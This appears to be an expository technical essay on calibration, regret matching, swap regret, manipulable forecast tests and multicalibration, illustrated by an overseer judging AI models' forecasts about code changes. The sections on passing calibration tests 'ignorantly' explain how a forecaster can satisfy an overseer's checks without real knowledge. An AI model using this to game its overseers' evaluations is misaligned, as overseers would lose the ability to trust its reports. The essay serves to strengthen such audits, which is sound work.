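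Without calibration, play can fail to converge to a correlated equilibrium. This happens in Shapley's game under fictitious play, an older learning rule in which each player best-responds to the overall frequencies of the other's past actions. Play cycles through the six cells where one player wins, staying longer in each cell every time around.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will approach. Foster and Vohra also proved that in almost every game, suitable calibrated forecasts can lead to any of the correlated equilibria. In Shapley's game, calibrated players might therefore win 1/2 of a point per round or only 1/3.

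### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule that reaches correlated equilibrium without any forecasts. After playing move j, a player calculates, for each other move k, how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had played k every time they played j. The regret R(j, k) is this increase, or 0 if the change would not have helped. In the next round, the player switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ, where μ is a fixed number large enough to keep the total probability of switching below 1. Otherwise they repeat j.

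Suppose that Row has played Shapley's game 100 times and has just played 1. Playing 2 in place of every 1 would have won 10 more points, and playing 3 would have won 5 fewer. The regrets are therefore 0.1 for 2 and 0 for 3. With μ = 5, Row switches to 2 with probability 0.02 and plays 1 again with probability 0.98.

Hart and Mas-Colell call this rule regret matching. They proved that if every player uses it, the observed frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. Their proof uses the fact that, however the players choose their actions, the observed frequencies approach that set exactly when all the players' regrets approach zero.

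Regret matching relies on every player using the rule. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a variant that makes one player's regrets vanish whatever the others do. The switching probabilities form a matrix, and the player draws each new move from the matrix's stationary distribution instead of making one random switch from the last move. Another round of switching would leave this distribution unchanged. Foster and Vohra's appendix uses the same condition to choose forecasts.

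### One learner for each action

In 2007, Blum and Mansour used a stationary distribution to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. This is useful because external regret is easy to control. Exponential weights, a standard algorithm, gives every action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that increases with the payoff the action would have earned in that round. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the algorithm's average external regret is at most 2√(ln N / T) for N actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1.

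Blum and Mansour run N copies of such a learner, one for each action. The copy for "approve" handles the occasions on which the overseer approves, and keeps external regret low on those occasions. This seems circular, because the overseer's action determines which copy is in charge, while the copies determine the action. The stationary distribution resolves the circle. In each round:

1. Each copy recommends probabilities for all N actions. These recommendations form the rows of a matrix Q.
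2. The algorithm finds probabilities p that satisfy p = pQ.
3. It draws an action from p.
4. After the round, it learns the loss of every action. It multiplies these losses by pᵢ, the probability of action i, and passes the results to copy i.

Because p = pQ, drawing an action directly from p is equivalent to choosing copy i with probability pᵢ and then following its recommendation.

Suppose that the only actions are approving and holding for review. The copy for approving recommends (0.7, 0.3), that is, approving with probability 0.7 and holding with probability 0.3. The copy for holding recommends (0.4, 0.6). The probability of approving must then satisfy

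p₁ = 0.7p₁ + 0.4p₂,

so 0.3p₁ = 0.4p₂. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, p = (4/7, 3/7).

If approving has a loss of 1 and holding has a loss of 0, the overseer's expected loss is 4/7. The copy for approving receives the losses (4/7, 0). It recommended approving with probability 0.7, so its own loss is 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. The copy for holding receives (3/7, 0). It recommended approving with probability 0.4, so its own loss is 0.4 × 3/7, or about 0.171. The copies' losses add up to about 0.571, or 4/7, which equals the overseer's expected loss.

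This equality holds in every round and is the main step in the proof. Suppose that each copy has total external regret of at most R. Then copy i loses at most R more than any fixed action would have lost on its share of the losses, including the action φ(i) that a given swap puts in place of i. Summing over all N copies, the overseer's actual loss is at most its loss after the swap plus N × R, so its swap regret is at most N × R.

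A more careful calculation, which accounts for the copies dividing the losses between them, gives a total swap regret of order √(TN log N). Hartline states the bound per round as 2√(N ln N / T). With three actions and 10,000 changes, this is about 0.036 of the payoff range, or 1.8 points per change in the running example. If the overseer learns only the payoff of the action they took, Blum and Mansour's bound is N times larger.

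The same algorithm can choose forecasts from a grid under squared loss. Balancing its swap regret against the width of the grid gives an ECE that shrinks roughly as T^(−1/5), which is slower than the T^(−1/3) rate from the minimax proof.

### Faster methods for many actions

The factor N makes little difference when an overseer has three actions, but it matters a great deal with thousands. For 1,000 actions, Hartline's formulas guarantee an average external regret of 0.1 after about 2,800 rounds, but the same average swap regret only after about 2.8 million rounds.

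Blum and Mansour showed that a learner cannot avoid swap regret of order √(TN) if the adversary reacts to the actions drawn and regret depends on those actions. They left open whether a learner could do better if regret depended only on the probabilities it assigned to actions. Peng and Rubinstein showed in 2023 that it could, in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently showed the same that year in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*.

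In the version by Dagan and colleagues, the algorithm runs d layers of external-regret learners. Learners in the top layer keep each recommendation for a very long block of rounds, those in the next layer for shorter blocks, and those in the bottom layer for a single round. The algorithm plays an even mixture of the d current recommendations. If a recommendation lasts a whole block, swapping it for another action can yield no more reward than the best fixed action for that block. The learner one layer down comes within ε of that action's average reward, because it works through the same block in smaller steps. When we add up the possible gains from swaps, the best fixed action's reward in one layer therefore nearly cancels against the reward of the next layer, and the average swap regret is at most ε + 1/d.

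If each learner needs M updates to reduce its external regret to ε, the procedure takes M^d rounds. The number of actions, N, affects only M, which grows as log N. For a fixed target, this is an exponential improvement on Blum and Mansour, but the number of rounds rises very quickly as the target gets stricter. With 1,000 actions, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, M is about 2,800, so guaranteeing a swap regret of 0.2 takes more than 10³⁴ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method needs fewer than a million. The new method needs fewer rounds only when the number of actions is astronomically large, as with complete strategies for poker.

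Both groups proved that, in general, the number of rounds must grow either almost in proportion to N or exponentially in some power of 1/ε. This growth can be avoided when the losses have more structure. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves a total swap regret of about √T, even with infinitely many actions, when actions are points on a line and losses are convex and do not change too steeply. Squared loss on forecasts between 0 and 1 meets these conditions.

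### Why low external regret is not enough

Low external regret means that following the forecasts is at least about as good as ignoring them and always taking the same action. But the forecasts may still be badly wrong. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster predicts 25% half the time and 75% the other half, but the event never happens when the forecast is 25% and always happens when it is 75%. Everyone who best-responds to these forecasts still does at least as well as with the best fixed action, whatever their payoffs are.

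Swap regret can still be large, as it was with forecaster C. If the forecasts are about 1,000 code changes, with the earlier payoffs, the overseer holds the 500 changes rated 75% for review. All 500 were safe, so approving them would have earned another 3,000 points.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless argues that forecasters should aim for low external regret for every decision maker, partly because they can achieve it faster than calibration. That is a reasonable aim if the overseer would otherwise have to act without forecasts. But low external regret doesn't justify treating a forecast of 75% as a 75% chance, and an overseer who kept records would soon stop doing so.

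In games, low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed move before hearing the referee's instruction. Hartline gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, with a large penalty for both players if they tie. The referee always tells one player to play paper and the other scissors, choosing at random who gets which. Each player wins half the time. Always playing rock would do equally well, and always playing paper or scissors would do worse because of the ties, so neither player has external regret. But a player who hears "paper" knows the other was told to play scissors, and should play rock. External regret doesn't measure this gain because it doesn't account for the information in the instruction, just as it doesn't account for the information in a forecast.

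An opponent who knows how a player learns can also exploit this weakness. In results that Hartline reviews, such an opponent can earn more against some learners with low external regret than it could by committing to the best possible strategy and letting the learner adapt. The opponent can't make this extra gain against a learner with no swap regret.

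## 1998 to 2023: passing a calibration test without knowledge

Foster's forecaster uses only its own record, so it can be calibrated about rain without any weather data, and about code changes without reading any code. So a good calibration record doesn't prove expertise. Between 2001 and 2008, game theorists proved that a forecaster who knows the test in advance can pass almost any reasonable test, even a harder one, without knowing anything about the subject.

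*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how a forecaster can pass a very weak test without knowing anything about the weather. The test only checks that the average forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, it says 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 100 days the average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency. This rule amounts to predicting each day that yesterday's weather will continue. If rainy and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong, but the forecaster still passes.

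An ordinary calibration test would catch this forecaster but not Foster's. In 2001 Ehud Lehrer proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests that select days by past outcomes, such as the days that follow a rainy day. Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every reasonable test with a deadline, and in 2008 he and Wojciech Olszewski extended it to tests without a deadline.

### The minimax argument for tests in general

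Sandroni's theorem assumes that the overseer passes or fails the forecaster after a fixed number of forecasts, and that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Under these assumptions, some randomized strategy passes with probability 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a forecaster who uses such a strategy as passing the test "ignorantly".

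The proof resembles Hart's proof that calibration is possible:

1. **Treat the test as a game.** An adversary chooses the outcomes. The forecaster scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing.
2. **Let the forecaster know the adversary's mixed strategy.** As in Hart's proof, the forecaster can then work out the true probabilities. It announces them, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. **Remove the inside knowledge.** By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that does as well against every adversary, including one that simply fixes a sequence in advance.

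If an overseer's test on 1,000 code changes wrongly fails a perfectly informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, a forecaster that has never read any code can pass it 95% of the time. This is true whatever the test measures, so adding more statistical checks does not help.

Olszewski and Sandroni's version lets the overseer test forever and fail the forecaster at any point. It requires only that the decision depend on outcomes so far and on forecasts actually made. The chance of passing is then at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero.

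Penalties do not screen out uninformed forecasters either. Suppose the overseer gives the forecaster 5 points in advance and takes away 100 if it fails the test. An informed forecaster accepts only if its chance of failing is at most 5%. But an uninformed forecaster can then reduce its chance of failing to barely more than 5%, so any advance slightly above 5 points attracts both.

The theorem also covers any countable list of selection rules, including rules that use both forecasts and past outcomes. Dawid's computable tests form such a list. But a forecaster would have to learn a good deal to pass all of them. If the true probabilities follow a computable rule, one of the tests selects the days on which the forecast is more than one percentage point too high, and the forecaster can pass that test only if such days eventually stop. The forecaster is therefore "ignorant" only in the sense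 of starting without knowledge.

The overseer gains some protection by keeping secret how it will choose a test. If it picks one at random, the forecaster needs to know only how likely each test is in order to pass. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can pass every test their theorem covers, so a forecaster who cannot guess how the overseer will choose has no guarantee of passing.

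The overseer may also know something about how the outcomes arise. If they are independent draws with one fixed probability, the overseer can estimate that probability and does not need an expert. A less extreme case is *exchangeable* outcomes, whose order carries no information. For these, *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a test can separate informed from uninformed forecasters with an infinite record but not with any finite one.

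### Ways out and their costs

Olszewski and Sandroni describe the problem as a choice among three properties of a test: rarely failing an informed forecaster, using only the forecasts actually made, and being impossible to pass without knowledge. A test can have any two of these properties, but not all three. For example, a test that fails everyone has the last two.

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that an overseer can expose uninformed forecasters by demanding, in advance, a forecast for every day after every possible history. The overseer can then use forecasts for situations that never arose, such as what the forecaster would have said on Friday if it had rained on Thursday. The minimax argument no longer works because it requires each failure to depend on a finite number of forecasts.

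Anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on invented histories, but that may not make this kind of test practical. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the forecaster can still manipulate the test if its theory covers only a fixed number of days ahead. Fortnow and Vohra add that nobody could carry out the known tests of complete theories, because some need an unlimited number of steps and others rely on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis, which are assumptions about infinite sets.

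*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, 2008) and *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Colin Stewart, 2008) study tests that compare one forecaster's predictions with a rival's.

One way to compare forecasters A and B is to divide the probability B gave each actual outcome by the probability A gave it, then multiply the ratios. Suppose B rates every code change 90% safe and A rates every change 50% safe. Each safe change multiplies the product by 1.8, and each unsafe one multiplies it by 0.2. After ten changes, nine of them safe, the product is 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 in B's favor.

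An ignorant rival cannot reliably overturn an informed forecaster's lead. If the informed forecaster announces the true probability q and the rival announces a, the rival's lead changes on average by a factor of

q × (a/q) + (1 − q) × (1 − a)/(1 − q) = 1.

Whatever strategy the rival uses, its lead therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that the lead ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most 5%.

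Feinberg and Stewart's test checks calibration separately for each pair of forecasts. A fails and B passes because 90% of the changes that A rates 50% and B rates 90% turn out to be safe.

Comparing two forecasters works only if one of them is informed. If neither is, one may still do better than the other. If an overseer's two AI models learned from much the same data, they will also probably miss some of the same flaws.

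**Exploiting limits on computation.** Sandroni's theorem does not limit how much computation the forecaster may need. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. The overseer reads the outcomes as binary digits, which may encode a number followed by its prime factors, such as 3,233, 61 and 53. The forecaster fails if the factors are correct but, once the number was known, its forecasts gave them a probability below ε.

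A forecaster that knows the true probabilities rarely fails the test, because it fails only when an outcome with a true probability below ε occurs. To pass, an ignorant forecaster must give a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of any number that might come up. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing digits at random according to the forecasts and checking the result. With ε = 5%, this would take at most 20 attempts on average.

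The test relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits.

As far as the public evidence shows, this assumption still stood in early December 2026, although recent events have raised doubts about it. Rousseau (2026) proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))* that an algorithm can factor N without randomness in time that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. The previous bound for such algorithms was about N^(1/5). Randomized algorithms were already that fast, and the new bound is not polynomial in the number of digits.

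In November, rumors spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found an efficient factoring algorithm. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of November 25. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 30 that he could not dismiss the rumors but had no specific information that the labs could endanger current encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so the statement does not show whether factoring has become easier.

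Fortnow and Vohra have another test that would still work if factoring turned out to be fast. To pass it without knowledge, a forecaster must solve the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. An efficient method for these would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether any such method exists is essentially the P versus NP question. Recht (2026) notes in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that fifty years of failed attempts suggest the answer is no but don't prove it.

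Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. That may be true of elaborate tests, but an ignorant forecaster such as Foster's can pass a calibration test with simple arithmetic. Fortnow and Vohra's own tests also expose an ignorant forecaster only if the outcomes encode solutions to hard computational problems of the right form, such as factoring large numbers, and outcomes like rain and software failures do not.

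### Calibeating: keeping the expertise and correcting the numbers

A forecaster who only runs Foster's method ignores anything they know about the subject. Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise, which they measure by the refinement score.

Calibration error is easy to correct in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, we can replace every 70% with 40%, and correct the other forecasts in the same way. This removes the calibration error and leaves refinement unchanged. But an overseer needs the corrected forecast before the outcome is known.

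Foster and Hart's solution is to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on the *previous* occasions when the expert made that forecast. Suppose forecaster C has said 75% 20 times and 18 of those changes were safe. The next time C says 75%, the overseer reads it as 90%. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because it beats the expert's Brier score by the expert's calibration score, up to a term that vanishes. If the expert uses k different forecast values, then after T forecasts

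new Brier score ≤ expert's Brier score − expert's calibration score + k(ln T + 1)/T.

C uses two values, and has a Brier score of 0.1125 and a calibration score of 0.0225. If those scores stay the same as the record grows, the guarantee improves as follows:

| Forecasts (T) | Error term | Guaranteed Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.106 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.092 |

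After 100 forecasts, the guarantee is useless because C's own score is better than the guaranteed score. After 10,000 forecasts, the guaranteed score is close to 0.09, which is B's score and the best possible with C's way of sorting the changes.

The best fixed label for a level set is its final frequency, which is unknown in advance. Foster and Hart show that using the running frequency instead increases the total squared error by exactly 1/i of the squared error made on the ith occasion. Each squared error is at most 1, so the increase over n occasions is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. Summing the increases over all k level sets and dividing by T gives the bound. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the guarantee holds against an adversary even though the rule uses no randomness.

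Oakes and Dawid's results still apply. The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated, and an overseer who acts on them can lose many points. Suppose the expert gives every change the same rating, so that the corrected forecast is the share of changes that have been safe so far. An attacker makes the next change unsafe whenever this share is above 85%, and safe otherwise. The share settles near 85%, and the Brier score is as good as the theorem guarantees. But with the payoffs used earlier, the overseer approves all the unsafe changes and holds all the safe ones for review. This earns 0.15 × (−40) + 0.85 × 4 = −2.6 points per change, while approving everything would have earned 2.5.

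Foster and Hart also prove that a randomized rule can both calibeat the expert and be calibrated, which rules out this kind of failure. Even then, some decision makers may be better off with the original expert. Every decision problem gives rise to a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which honest forecasts have the lowest expected loss. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but does worse under another proper rule.

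To avoid this, they propose *complete* calibeating, which groups cases by both the expert's forecast and the new forecast, and aims to match the refinement score of these finer groups. In the long run, anyone with bounded payoffs can then best-respond to the new forecasts and ignore the expert's without losing anything.

The same approach can combine several experts by sorting cases according to all their forecasts at once, but the number of groups grows quickly. After 10,000 cases, the error term of the running-frequency rule is about 0.011 with one expert who uses 11 forecast values, and about 0.12 with two such experts, because there are then 121 combinations of forecasts.

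### What an overseer can infer from a good record

If a forecaster has a good calibration record, a person who best-responds to its forecasts has little swap regret over the cases in that record, whether the forecaster understood the subject or merely corrected its past errors. To tell which, the overseer also needs evidence about refinement. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee calibration but not good refinement. For example, if the outcomes are like tosses of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.25.

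A Brier score means little without a comparison. If 98% of code changes are safe, always forecasting 98% gives a score of 0.0196, which looks excellent but takes no skill. The overseer should therefore compare an AI model's score with the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, and with a rival model's score on the same changes. It also helps to look at the changes where the two models' forecasts differ, as in Feinberg and Stewart's test.

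An overseer who records outcomes can correct a model's miscalibration but cannot supply the knowledge it lacks. Once the overseer has learned to read C's 75% as 90% and its 25% as 10%, C is about as useful to them as B. Relabeling cannot make A's forecasts more useful, because A gives the same forecast for every change.

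## 2018: calibration within many overlapping groups

An AI model gives each of 100 code changes a 70% chance of being safe, and 70 of them turn out to be safe, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these changes. But 40 of the changes touch security code, and only 20 of those are safe. Of the other 60, 50 are safe. The forecast is 20 percentage points too high for the security changes and about 13 points too low for the rest, and these errors cancel out when all 100 changes are counted together.

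The overseer loses 40 points as a result. With the payoffs used earlier, the best response to 70% is to hold every change for review, which earns 70 × 4 − 30 × 6 = 100 points. Rejecting the 40 security changes and reviewing the rest would earn 50 × 4 − 10 × 6 = 140. Swap regret does not count this loss, because a swap has to replace the action on all the held changes at once.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, addressed this weakness as a problem of fairness. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. Those forecasts are calibrated within the group, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay. The paper proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection.

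Recalibrating each group separately doesn't achieve this when groups overlap. A bot's change to security code belongs to at least two groups, which may need different corrections.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be a collection of groups, and let p(x) be the forecast for a case with features x. A forecaster is multiaccurate, with tolerance α, if for every group S in C

|E[y − p(x) given x in S]| ≤ α.

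So the average forecast in each group is close to the group's observed frequency. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every forecast value v,

|Pr(y = 1 given x in S and p(x) = v) − v| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a fraction α of each group, because some forecast values may be too rare in the group to check. Collina and colleagues instead multiply the ECE within each group by the group's share of all cases and take the largest result. In the example, this multicalibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, although the overall ECE is 0.

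Multiaccuracy is much weaker than multicalibration. In an example adapted from *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026), every code change goes through ten automated checks and passes each with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A change is safe exactly when it passes the tenth check. Each group contains the changes that pass a given number of checks. A forecaster looks only at the first check, and gives a change a 100% chance of being safe if it passes and 0% otherwise. Within each group, changes are as likely to pass the first check as the tenth, so the forecaster is perfectly multiaccurate. But its forecasts are no better than coin tosses. It is not multicalibrated, because half of the changes it rates at 100% are unsafe.

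The strength of either condition depends on which groups are in the collection. Nobody can be right about every possible group, since one group consists of exactly the changes that went on to fail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and finds a group that did better than its forecasts. The forecaster may have missed something, or the group may have been lucky. They therefore hold the forecaster responsible for every group that a simple computation, such as a combination of four features or a small decision tree, could have picked out in advance from the available data. These groups don't have to match any category that people consider important.

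Dawid's selection rules anticipated this idea, since each rule defines a group, such as changes to security code. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023) trace the history in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Lehrer's 2001 theorem uses rules that ignore the current forecast, which corresponds to multiaccuracy. A 2003 theorem by Sandroni and two coauthors also allows rules that use the forecast, so it covers multicalibration. Both proofs use minimax arguments and give no practical method. The 2018 paper added an efficient algorithm for the batch setting.

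### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm can start from an existing model or from a forecast of 50% for everything. It then repeats three steps:

1. Search for a group S and a forecast value v such that the cases in S with forecasts near v are numerous enough to matter and have a clear bias. Call their share of all cases m, and their average error b, where b is the average of y − p.
2. Add b to the forecast for each of these cases, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
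3. Stop when no such group and value remain.

A correction for one group can spoil the forecasts for another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. The proof tracks the Brier score. Adding b to a forecast p reduces its squared error by

(y − p)² − (y − p − b)² = 2b(y − p) − b².

The average of y − p over the corrected cases is b, so their squared error falls by 2b² − b² = b² on average. The corrected cases are a share m of all cases, so the Brier score falls by m × b². Cutting off forecasts at 0 or 1 can lower the score further but never raise it.

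In the example, the Brier score starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The security changes have m = 0.4 and b = −0.2, so moving them from 70% to 50% lowers the score by 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. The changes still rated at 70% are now safe 83% of the time, so the predictions are no longer calibrated across all changes. The algorithm makes a second correction, with m = 0.6 and b = 0.133, which lowers the score by another 0.011, to about 0.183. The overseer now rejects the security changes, holds the others for review and earns 140 points.

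The score cannot fall below 0, which limits the number of corrections. A forecaster who says 50% every time starts at 0.25. If the algorithm corrects only biases of at least 5 percentage points that affect at least 1% of cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of groups in the collection. The finished forecaster is also fairly simple, since it is the original model plus a list of corrections.

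These calculations assume that the algorithm has the exact value of each bias. In practice, it estimates biases from a sample, and each correction changes the level sets it must check next. If it keeps reusing the same data, it may start to fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any estimate depends on a single case.

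Each correction lowers squared error, though estimation and rounding can add a little back, so multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of models we choose, some multicalibrated forecaster has squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in the set. If the corrections change a model's forecasts a lot, the new forecasts are much more accurate.

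### Auditing: finding the group that is wrong

The step that takes the most computation is auditing, the search for a group on which the predictions are miscalibrated. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four features. Checking these one by one is slow, and richer collections of groups are far too large to list.

We can also treat auditing as a learning problem. The auditor takes the cases with forecasts near v, labels each one with its error y − v, and looks for a group whose membership correlates with the labels. This is *weak agnostic learning*. If some function in a class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, the learner must find a function with at least some smaller correlation. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the class. The learner's function may not correspond to a group in the collection,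 but shifting the forecasts in proportion to it still lowers squared error.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone who can multicalibrate can solve the agnostic learning problem. Suppose half of all labels are 1, but 70% are 1 in some unknown group in the collection. A multicalibrated forecaster must average about 70% on that group. If it is also calibrated overall, guessing 1 whenever the forecast exceeds 50% does better than chance. Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under cryptographic assumptions, any multicalibration algorithm needs time that grows as a power of the number of groups for some collections.

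Casacuberta and colleagues proved in November 2026 that even multiaccuracy is as hard as agnostic learning. This is surprising because a single multiaccurate forecaster may be no better than a coin toss. Their method runs a multiaccuracy algorithm many times, changing the labels between runs to get different forecasters, and then combines them. The forecasters share any pattern that is detectable using the groups, while their other errors tend to cancel.

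Regulators and customers instead need to measure the multicalibration error of a model that somebody else trained. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that this can be harder than training a multicalibrated model. For some collections of groups, an efficient algorithm can produce a multicalibrated forecaster, but even approximating the error of a given forecaster is NP-hard. Auditing is difficult because forecasts for a group may be too high at some values and too low at others. An auditor has to find one group whose errors are large when added up over all values, and with m values there are 2^m combinations of "too high" and "too low".

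Swap multicalibration, a stricter condition, avoids this problem by allowing a different group for each forecast value, so the auditor can search each value separately. Okoroafor's method needs only 2m searches for the best-fitting group. A low swap error guarantees a low ordinary error, so an overseer can use it to certify a model, but the ordinary error can be low even when the swap error is high.

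### Auditing by predicting the model's loss

Every probability forecast implies an estimate of its own error. If a change has probability p of being safe, the expected squared error of forecasting p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 70%. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a second model, which sees the forecast and the features of the case, can predict the squared error better than this formula exactly when the forecasts violate multicalibration. The one exception is a violation at forecasts of 50%, where the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the change is safe.

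The reason is a short piece of algebra. The difference between the actual and the expected squared error is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

To improve on p(1 − p), the second model must therefore predict something about y − p, and a multicalibrated forecaster's errors do not correlate with any function in the chosen class. In the running example, the average squared error is 0.29 for the security changes and 0.157 for the others. A second model that predicts these two figures does better than one that predicts 0.21 for every change, and the difference shows where the forecasts are wrong.

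If the second model's mean squared error is lower by a, it reveals a multicalibration violation of at least a/2. Conversely, a violation of size β yields a second model whose error is lower by at least β². Both statements weight the violation by 1 − 2p, which is zero at the blind spot, p = 50%. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, so no second model can improve on that estimate, even if the event always occurs. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

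The overseer can use this as a practical audit, since standard regression software can train the second model. In experiments on credit and marketing data, the second model had a larger advantage when the original model was less well multicalibrated. Finding no advantage is weaker evidence, because a more powerful regression might have found one.

### The online algorithm: a bettor and a forecaster

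Collina and colleagues explain the algorithm for the online setting as a contest between the forecaster and a bettor, simulated by the algorithm, who bets against the forecasts. Each possible bet names a group, a forecast value and a direction, for example "changes to security code rated at 70% are safe less often than that". If p is the forecast and y is the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), this bet pays p − y, and a bet in the opposite direction pays y − p. A bet pays nothing in rounds to which it does not apply.

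In each round:

1. The bettor divides a stake of 1 among the bets using exponential weights, so that bets with better records get more.
2. The forecaster sees the new change and the stakes, and chooses a forecast, possibly at random, that keeps the bettor's expected winnings close to zero or below, whatever the outcome.
3. The outcome arrives, and the bettor updates the stakes.

The forecaster can always carry out step 2. Let W(p) be the bettor's net stake on "safer than forecast" if the forecaster announces p. The bettor then wins W(p) × (y − p).

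- If W(1) is zero or positive, the forecaster says 100%, and the bettor cannot win because y is never above 1.
- If W(0) is zero or negative, it says 0%, and the bettor again cannot win.
- Otherwise W is positive at 0 and negative at 1. As in Foster's method, the forecaster then chooses at random between two neighboring values where W stops being positive, with probabilities that make the stakes cancel.

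Suppose W is 0.2 at 70% and −0.1 at 71%. The forecaster says 70% with probability 1/3 and 71% with probability 2/3. The bettor then expects to win less than 0.001 whether or not the change is safe.

Exponential weights give the bettor low external regret, so no single bet can have won much more than the bettor did. The bettor won almost nothing, so every bet has low average winnings, and therefore every violation is small. With N bets and T rounds, the largest violation is of order √(log N / T), plus a small rounding term.

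For the 63 million groups above, with 100 forecast values and two directions, N is about 12.5 billion. After a million changes, Hartline's formula for exponential weights, doubled because a bet can lose as well as win, limits m × b to about 0.02. If the changes in one group with one forecast value made up a tenth of all changes, their forecasts could still have a bias of 20 percentage points. To limit the ECE within each group, the bettor needs a separate bet for every pattern of directions across the forecast values, which weakens the guarantee.

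The logarithm keeps the error low, but the bettor still has to update 12.5 billion stakes in every round. Garg and colleagues avoided listing the groups by using an online regression algorithm, relying on an equivalence between multicalibration and a kind of swap regret under squared loss. Ordinary swap regret compares a forecast of 70% with another fixed number, but here the replacement may depend on the features of the case, for example "50% for security code and 83% otherwise". For suitable classes of functions, a forecaster is multicalibrated exactly when no such replacement would lower its squared error among the cases that received the same forecast. Their method was efficient for linear functions, but its error shrank only as T^(−1/4), and they left open whether an efficient method could match the faster T^(−1/2) rate of standard online learning.

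### The 2026 reduction and general swap regret

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, showed that it could, for a version of multicalibration that does not sort forecasts into bins. Their algorithm has the same structure as the contest above, but the bettor can be any learner with low external regret. The tests can be any class of functions of the features and the forecast, even an infinite one such as all polynomials up to a given degree with bounded coefficients. Outcomes can also be lists of numbers instead of a single yes or no, in which case the forecaster's step becomes what they call an expected variational inequality, which efficient algorithms can solve.

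The proof takes only a few lines. In each round, the forecaster limits the winnings of the test that the learner chose to some small εₜ. Over all rounds, the best test wins at most the learner's regret more than the learner's own choices do. So

total multicalibration error ≤ regret + Σₜ εₜ.

Improvements in online learning therefore carry over directly. For example, some learners can handle losses that arrive late, which helps an overseer who finds out weeks later whether a change was safe. If every outcome takes 100 rounds to arrive instead of one, the bound for one such learner is about seven times larger.

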